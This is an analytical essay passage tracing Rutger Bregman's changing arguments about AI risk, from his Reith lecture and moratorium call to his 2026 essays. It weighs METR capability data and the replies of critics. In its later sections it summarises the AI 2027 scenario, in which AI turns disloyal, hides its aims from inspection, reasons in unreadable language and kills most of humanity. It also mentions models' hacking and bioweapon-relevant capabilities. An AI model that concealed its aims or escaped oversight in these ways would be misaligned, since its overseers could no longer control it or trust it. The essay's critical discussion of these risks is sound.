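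Most of those who welcomed the lecture took it to be about phones. The Observer had already printed part of it as *We need a new temperance movement to beat our addiction to screens* (2025). In Herald Scotland's *New ‘Temperance Movement’ is needed to tame the social evil* (2025), a columnist found the prediction of a revolt "startling, and convincing" and added disinformation and online misogyny to Bregman's list of harms. Smartphone Free Childhood's *The Reith Lectures on moral change* recommended the second and fourth lectures as "full of parallels" with the campaign group's own work. The Canadian broadcaster CBC came closer to Bregman's larger worry. It repeated the fourth lecture in January as *Why AI needs limits so humans can flourish* (2026) and introduced it as an alarm about existential risks.

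### The protests against nuclear weapons

Bregman's other comparison is more useful for understanding the danger of losing control of AI. Bertrand Russell led mass protests against the nuclear arms race, and Bregman told the Stanford audience that an AI arms race may soon meet the same resistance. Russell became the first president of Britain's Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament in 1958, and in 1961 he went to prison for a week at 89.

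The campaign never persuaded Britain to give up its bomb, but protest had more success against testing. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It is uncertain how much the protesters contributed, because the Cuban missile crisis had badly frightened the governments the year before. But the protesters had an unusually good argument, since radioactive strontium from the tests was turning up in milk and children's teeth. It also helped that countries could detect one another's atmospheric tests from a distance. Underground tests stayed legal because the two superpowers couldn't agree on inspections.

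AI is more like the underground tests. Training a model doesn't contaminate milk as fallout did, and a foreign government can't easily tell what a rival is training. Unlike campaigners against hydrogen bombs, AI campaigners would also be asking people to give up something they use and like.

Bregman admires the persistence of earlier movements. He told The Great Simplification that of the 68 women who met at Seneca Falls in 1848 to demand their rights, only one lived to see American women win the vote in 1920. Their example is inspiring for people fighting a wrong that will still exist in seventy years, but less encouraging if the danger is a race that could be over in a few. The test ban is the more hopeful precedent, because it came only five years after Russell's campaign began.

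### AI companies and the case for a moratorium

Bregman was blunter in interviews than in the lectures. In September 2025, the host of The Great Simplification asked him what he would like to discuss if he came back in a year. One of his two answers was AI, which he called "by far the most important thing that's happening in the world". He said, in stronger language, that nobody has any idea what they are doing with it. He wanted a moratorium like the one on human cloning.

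About twenty minutes earlier in the same conversation, he had complained about the culture's gloom over technology. His example, the contraceptive pill, helps reconcile the two remarks. Katharine McCormick, a suffragette who had inherited a fortune, decided that women needed one and paid a scientist to develop it. Bregman likes technology that somebody wants for a good reason. He sees no comparable reason to race towards AI, and he thinks the public should have a say in whether to build it and how fast.

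His view of Silicon Valley is similarly mixed. He compared Jeff Bezos, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg to the robber barons of the nineteenth century. But he admires how ambitiously young founders think, and said the fight against pandemics and extreme poverty needs the same attitude. He objects to what they use that ambition for. In the Stanford lecture, he accused many of the brightest minds of building "a single great Moloch" that devours people's attention, a reference to the god to whom parents sacrificed their children.

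That is a fairly clear answer to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's question of whether building AI can be a moral pursuit. But *Moral Ambition* doesn't settle the question as neatly as Bregman's tone implies. Some people at AI companies sincerely believe that they are working to cure diseases, or that careful developers should build advanced AI before careless ones do. They have the idealism and drive that Bregman asks for. He disagrees with them about whether anyone can make such systems safe, which is a question of fact.

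By September, Bregman had come to doubt that alignment research would make AI safe. He said that people who trusted it to do so had dominated the field, and he wanted "a much broader social democratic movement" to stop the race instead. His first substantial public remarks on AI safety were therefore partly a criticism of the field. He called on citizens to organise and gave researchers no particular role.

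These remarks also help to date his change of mind. In *Yes, you should panic about AI*, Bregman (2026) recalls siding for years with critics who called AI a con, and laughing in 2024 when ChatGPT couldn't count the letters in "strawberry". He had evidently stopped agreeing with those critics by September 2025. He may have kept his low opinion of safety careers for longer, since someone who expects alignment research to fail can be very frightened of AI and still think the researchers are wasting their talent.

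## The 2026 essays on AI denial and panic, and the replies

In June 2026, seven months after the Stanford lecture, Bregman criticized his own political side in *An Inconvenient Truth About AI*, an essay and video named after Al Gore's 2006 film about climate change. He thinks that progressives, who were furious about climate denial, are now in "AI denial", his term for refusing to accept that AI is powerful and improving fast.

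Bregman compares AI sceptics to climate change deniers because, he says, both retreat from one claim to another. Opponents of climate policy first said the planet wasn't warming, then that people weren't the cause, then that it wouldn't be so bad, and finally that it would cost too much to fix. In his account, AI sceptics started with the 2021 argument by the linguist Emily Bender and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru that language models are "stochastic parrots" that imitate text without understanding it. Once models could pass medical exams and win medals in mathematics, Bregman says, the sceptics claimed that no serious business used AI, and then that the industry was a bubble.

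Bregman is most convincing when he answers sceptics who call AI a bubble. They often cite an MIT study in which 95 per cent of corporate AI projects brought no measurable return. Following the podcaster Rob Wiblin, he points out that the 95 per cent includes the 80 per cent of companies that never tried a project. If only 20 per cent of companies tried and 5 per cent of all companies succeeded, a quarter of those that tried succeeded. He is less convincing when he says that a crash would hardly matter because the data centres would remain, as the railways did after the nineteenth-century bubbles. Unlike rails, which last for decades, AI chips go out of date within a few years.

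### The METR figures

Bregman's main evidence is a chart from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, gives the same tasks to a model, and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from how long the task takes a person. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* defines a model's time horizon as the task length at which this predicted chance is 50 per cent.

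By Bregman's account, the longest time horizon was 30 seconds in 2022, 4 minutes in 2023, 40 minutes in 2024, 6 hours in 2025 and 12 hours in early 2026. He then says that AI capabilities are doubling every three months. His own figures show slightly slower growth, because a rise of eight to ten times a year means a doubling every 3.6 to 4 months. METR's original chart showed a doubling about every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Even a doubling every 3.6 months is a good deal slower than Bregman's claim implies:

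doubling every 3 months: 2^(12/3) = 16 times longer after a year

doubling every 3.6 months: 2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10 times longer after a year

Over five years, the faster rate gives about a million-fold growth and the slower one about 100,000-fold. Even the slower rate is extraordinary, and it does not support the view that AI has stalled.

The trend is more reliable than any single point on it. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by more than a factor of two in either direction. The 12-hour figure for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 is especially uncertain, and Fox, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, called it "likely noisy". According to METR's *February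 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks behind the original horizons took people eight hours or less, so few were long enough to test such a model.

Equal multiples on the chart don't represent equal progress either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This somewhat helps Bregman's case, since most of the rise in 2024 fell within this easier range and the rise in 2025 did not.

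The more serious limitation is that the tasks are well defined and mostly in software. A 12-hour horizon means that the model succeeds about half the time on such tasks of that length, not that it can replace a person for 12 hours. Horizons are shorter at higher reliability. METR has also begun to test judgement. It asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

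Everyday work may be even harder for AI. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projections from benchmark scores with data that OpenAI and Google published about their own use of AI. At 80 per cent reliability, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. A gap that large makes the chart a poor guide to when AI will be able to do a whole job, though it doesn't contradict the claim that AI is improving quickly.

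### Is doubting AI like denying climate change?

On 8 June, the blogger Louwrentius (2026) objected to the comparison in *I Think Rutger Bregman & the School for Moral Ambition*. Louwrentius contrasted the large body of research on human-caused warming with Bregman's hopes of a fifteen-hour working week, which seemed to rest on wishful thinking. The blogger also called the comparison a rhetorical trick and complained that Bregman dismisses writers who have collected evidence that AI doesn't deliver, such as Ed Zitron, a prominent critic of the AI industry.

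The point about working hours partly misses Bregman's argument, because he says that shorter hours will come only if people fight for them. Most of what he accuses sceptics of denying also concerns what AI can already do, which anyone can check. But Louwrentius is right about Bregman's forecasts. Physicists know why carbon dioxide warms the planet and can estimate how much warming a given amount will cause, but nobody has a comparable theory of how longer AI time horizons will affect an economy or a government. Anyone who still says that AI can't write working software is ignoring evidence, but that isn't true of someone who doubts that the next ten years will be among the wildest in history, as Bregman thinks they may be.

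The writer Dan Kagan-Kans made the comparison before Bregman, in Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* in February 2026. He noted that carbon dioxide makes up only 0.04 per cent of the atmosphere, which sounds too little to matter until one learns how it absorbs heat. Saying that a language model "just" predicts the next word is misleading in the same way, because it describes the mechanism but not how much it can do.

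Kagan-Kans's interviewees included Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a programme on the future of AI at the University of Cambridge and has spent decades trying to discuss advanced AI with left-leaning intellectuals. He said that there was "potentially a narrowing window" in which to engage and that he wanted views from across the political spectrum. He was sympathetic to the sceptics' distrust, explaining that they hear company heads say the technology might destroy the world, then watch them build it, and conclude that the warnings can't be sincere. He spoke four months before Bregman's essay appeared, so his remarks support its complaint about the left but not its proposals.

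Kagan-Kans thought left-wing politicians were doing better than left-wing intellectuals, an exception Bregman leaves out. He named Bernie Sanders, who was already warning Congress about AI. Other writers disputed the broader picture. Merchant rejected it in the title of his piece, *Actually, the left is winning the AI debate*. In Aftermath, Gita Jackson, a self-described "hard leftist and gadget lover", objected to the idea that a person's politics decide whether they are for or against technology. Bracy, in *The Critics are Right*, found the rebuttals thoughtful but still concluded that progressives risk losing the political battle over AI.

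Many people on the left distrust AI companies without denying that AI is powerful. In *Minimum Standards for Taking AI Seriously*, Nolan says that Anthropic stole one of his books to train its models, but he treats that as separate from what people should fear. The digital rights group Fight for the Future demands strict regulation in its statement *don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026). Bregman wants regulation too, so he risks insulting people who already agree with him when he calls the left deniers.

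Some of the people he names have not changed their views. In September, Gebru and Bender (2026) argued in *「超知能」近づく？ AI企業の誇大宣伝にだまされるな*, the Japanese edition of an article against AI hype, that the summer's hacking incidents were the result of poor security and that AI's mathematical results were less novel than they looked. Their view of the mathematics was soon outdated. In October, OpenAI released more than 700 papers with solutions to hundreds of open problems, and the Fields medallist Hugo Duminil-Copin wrote that he was "paralyzed" by the shock. Their argument that calling a model "runaway" shifts the blame from the company to its product has held up better.

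### Misuse, hacking and the intelligence curse

Bregman begins his account of the risks with biological weapons. An AI company hired David Relman, a biosecurity expert at Stanford, to test a chatbot before its release, and he found its answers so alarming that he had to go for a walk. In another test, ChatGPT did better than 94 per cent of specialist virologists on questions about laboratory work in their own fields. Bregman cites the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995 as proof that some people do want to kill on a mass scale. The cult had money and trained scientists but still failed to get the weapon it most wanted. That could mean that it would have succeeded with a chatbot's help, or that practical obstacles matter more than knowledge, and a written test can't show which is true.

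His next example is hacking. In April 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute reported that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find and exploit serious weaknesses in computer systems. Anthropic gave Mythos only to a small group of defenders. Bregman was glad that the company had a conscience, but added that "conscience is not a policy".

Bregman considers power the deepest risk, and explains it with an idea he credits to the researchers Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine. They call it the intelligence curse, after the resource curse that political scientists see in many oil states. For most of history, rulers could get money and soldiers only from their subjects. People who paid taxes and served in armies could demand a say in return, and Bregman thinks democracy grew out of that bargain. A ruler who lives off oil doesn't need the bargain and can neglect or repress the population. If AI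 systems do most of the work, including the fighting, whoever owns them may need the public as little as that ruler does. AI would not have to replace everyone for this to happen, because each job it takes over weakens the public's bargaining position a little.

An obedient AI would produce the curse just as well as one that escaped human control, and perhaps better. But oil doesn't ruin every country that has it. Bregman mentions Norway, which was a stable democracy with an effective tax system before it found oil. The same may hold for AI, in which case established democracies have more protection than the essay suggests, and the time to strengthen their institutions is before the money arrives. Who gets the profits also matters. A government can tax a company on its own soil, but European governments would struggle to tax American ones, and Bregman fears that this would leave the welfare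 state without enough money.

The June essay describes only harm done by people, and leaves out the danger Bregman had raised at Stanford, that people might lose control of machines. He discusses AI that builds better AI, and quotes the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who puts the chance of this by 2028 at 60 per cent. But he treats it as a reason to expect faster progress, not as a threat in itself.

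### Why he rejected a moratorium in June

Bregman wants governments to hire far more people who understand AI and to set up well-funded institutes like Britain's to test new models. He also wants AI treaties like those that limited nuclear weapons, and he wants democracies, especially in Europe, to build data centres quickly so that they have some power of their own.

Bregman rejects a moratorium because "It doesn't work." He argues that if California stops building data centres, Texas will build them, and if the democracies stop, the autocracies will take over. He doesn't mention in the essay that he had called for a moratorium nine months earlier. Louwrentius described the new position as "if we don't, somebody else will", an excuse for bad behaviour throughout history, and added that the public never had a say in any of this. In September 2025, Bregman was also complaining that the public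 had no say.

His argument works against a ban in one state or one country. It works less well against an international ban, because he believes that rival powers can agree on treaties. He also stresses that the Dutch company ASML makes the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips, and that democracies together control several such bottlenecks. If so, they could slow down their rivals as well as themselves. However, the nuclear precedent was slow. The first treaty to limit testing came 14 years after the Soviet Union's first bomb, and Bregman expects the decisive years for AI to be the next five to ten.

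Near the end, he writes that people should demand "much more than just AI safety". He wants them to share in the benefits, with every citizen owning a stake in the economy's machines and nobody having to work for a living. His demands still include safety, along with transparency and politicians whom technology companies haven't bought. He addresses these demands to voters, and comes closest to discussing careers when he asks for more talent in government.

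### "What a waste of talent"

By 11 November 2026, Bregman saw the machines themselves as the threat. In *Yes, you should panic about AI*, he recalled that when he used to meet young people working to prevent AI from going rogue, he considered their choice of career "a waste of talent". The phrase is harsh coming from Bregman, who had built a book and a school on the idea that consultants and bankers waste their talent, and had put people trying to prevent a catastrophe in the same group.

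He says he changed his mind by comparing forecasts. In his view, one group of experts said reasonable things about AI and was repeatedly wrong, while another said things that sounded insane and was repeatedly right. His evidence on the first group comes from the engineer Dan Luu, who checked 26 of Zitron's predictions and, by Bregman's count, found all but one wrong. In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, Luu looks closely at a November 2024 talk in which Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company". Meta's revenue grew 22 per cent that year and 22 per cent the next.

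Daniel Kokotajlo represents the second group. In 2021, when he worked at a small non-profit, he predicted that by 2026 AI agents would browse the web and carry out tasks by themselves, and that hundreds of millions of people would talk to chatbots. Both predictions came true. He is also the lead author of *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research, becomes disloyal to its makers and kills most of humanity in 2030. In a second ending, the leading company slows down and people stay in control.

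This is a lopsided test of track records, because Bregman compares one of the worst sceptics with one of the best forecasters. He could have chosen a forecaster with a much worse record, such as the futurist Ray Kurzweil. Kurzweil's admirers credit him with 86 per cent accuracy, but an earlier audit by Luu put the figure at 7 per cent. In 2001, Kurzweil predicted that people would have unlimited lifespans by 2011. A fair test would score everyone who made predictions about AI in 2021, including those who expected more progress than there was.

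### METR's investigation at Anthropic

Bregman's most recent evidence comes from a METR team that spent months studying how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. Bregman reports that the company now improves its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI accounts for roughly 80 per cent of the speed-up. He adds that AI led 1 per cent of Anthropic's AI research tasks in March and 26 per cent in August, and that events are five months ahead of the timeline in *AI 2027*.

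In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz reports the same findings more cautiously. He writes that METR's range for the speed-up is about 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI "probably" accounts for most of the speed-up. Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

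Still, people close to the subject took the result seriously. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), a METR researcher who did not work on the investigation, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. She wrote that if the speed-up keeps compounding, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. This supports Bregman's alarm much better than the time-horizon chart does, because it concerns the feedback loop itself. But it is one company's experience over a few months, and METR's finding about speed doesn't establish what a faster-improving system would do to people.

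### From capability to danger

Bregman compares forecasters and asks readers to trust Kokotajlo and others like him about what AI will do to people. Kokotajlo was right about what AI would be able to do, but Bregman needs a further argument to get from that to its effects on people. When he asks why the world still feels normal, Bregman limits his praise to forecasts of capabilities and grants the sceptics a point.

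Luu discusses a case in which only one of the two kinds of forecast was right. The biologist Paul Ehrlich warned in the 1960s that India couldn't possibly feed 200 million more people by 1980. The population grew much as he expected, but the famines he predicted didn't come. He hadn't foreseen that people would respond with new crop varieties and farming methods that raised harvests.

The disaster in *AI 2027* also requires more than capable AI. The systems must acquire aims their makers did not intend, hide them well enough to pass inspection, and gain the means to act on them. And the company must carry on because a rival is close behind. Kokotajlo's accurate forecasts from 2021 are little evidence of whether AI will develop hidden aims. But they do remove one common reason for calm, the belief that AI would never be capable enough for such aims to matter.

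A group of Dutch academics and journalists pointed to this gap in September, in a letter to Vrij Nederland about the technology commentator Alexander Klöpping, who had spoken on a talk show about the chance that AI will exterminate humanity. They replied that nobody has ever provided a basis for the 10 per cent figure in circulation, and that a hacking incident with language models does not amount to a machine trying to escape. They also argued that AI agents depend on ordinary software and network connections, which people can monitor and shut off. This is a good answer about today's systems, provided that somebody is monitoring them, but it is less reassuring about the systems in *AI 2027*, whose reasoning is in a language that no human can read.

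### What the November video asks of people

Bregman released a video version in late November. According to Foster's *Do we really need to panic about AI?* (2026), it ends by asking viewers to call their representatives, protest, donate to AI safety organisations and talk to others about the danger. Foster found this ludicrous. He argued that phoning a senator is far too passive if AI may kill everyone within five years, and contrasted it with the anarchists who took up arms against fascism in Spain.

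The mismatch he noticed is real, but violence would not be an adequate response either, because it would discredit the people calling for restraint and leave other companies free to continue. Ordinary politics has sometimes worked on this scale, as with the test ban. A better complaint is that the video's requests are too general. Money for AI safety organisations can fund research, lobbying or public campaigns, and a call to a representative achieves most when the caller asks for something specific.

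Foster's list includes neither a career in AI safety nor a pause, but the November argument weakens Bregman's June case against a moratorium. He had feared that if democracies stopped, they would hand the future to autocracies. That fear makes sense if the winner of the race controls what it builds, but if nobody can control it, an autocracy would gain nothing by building it first.
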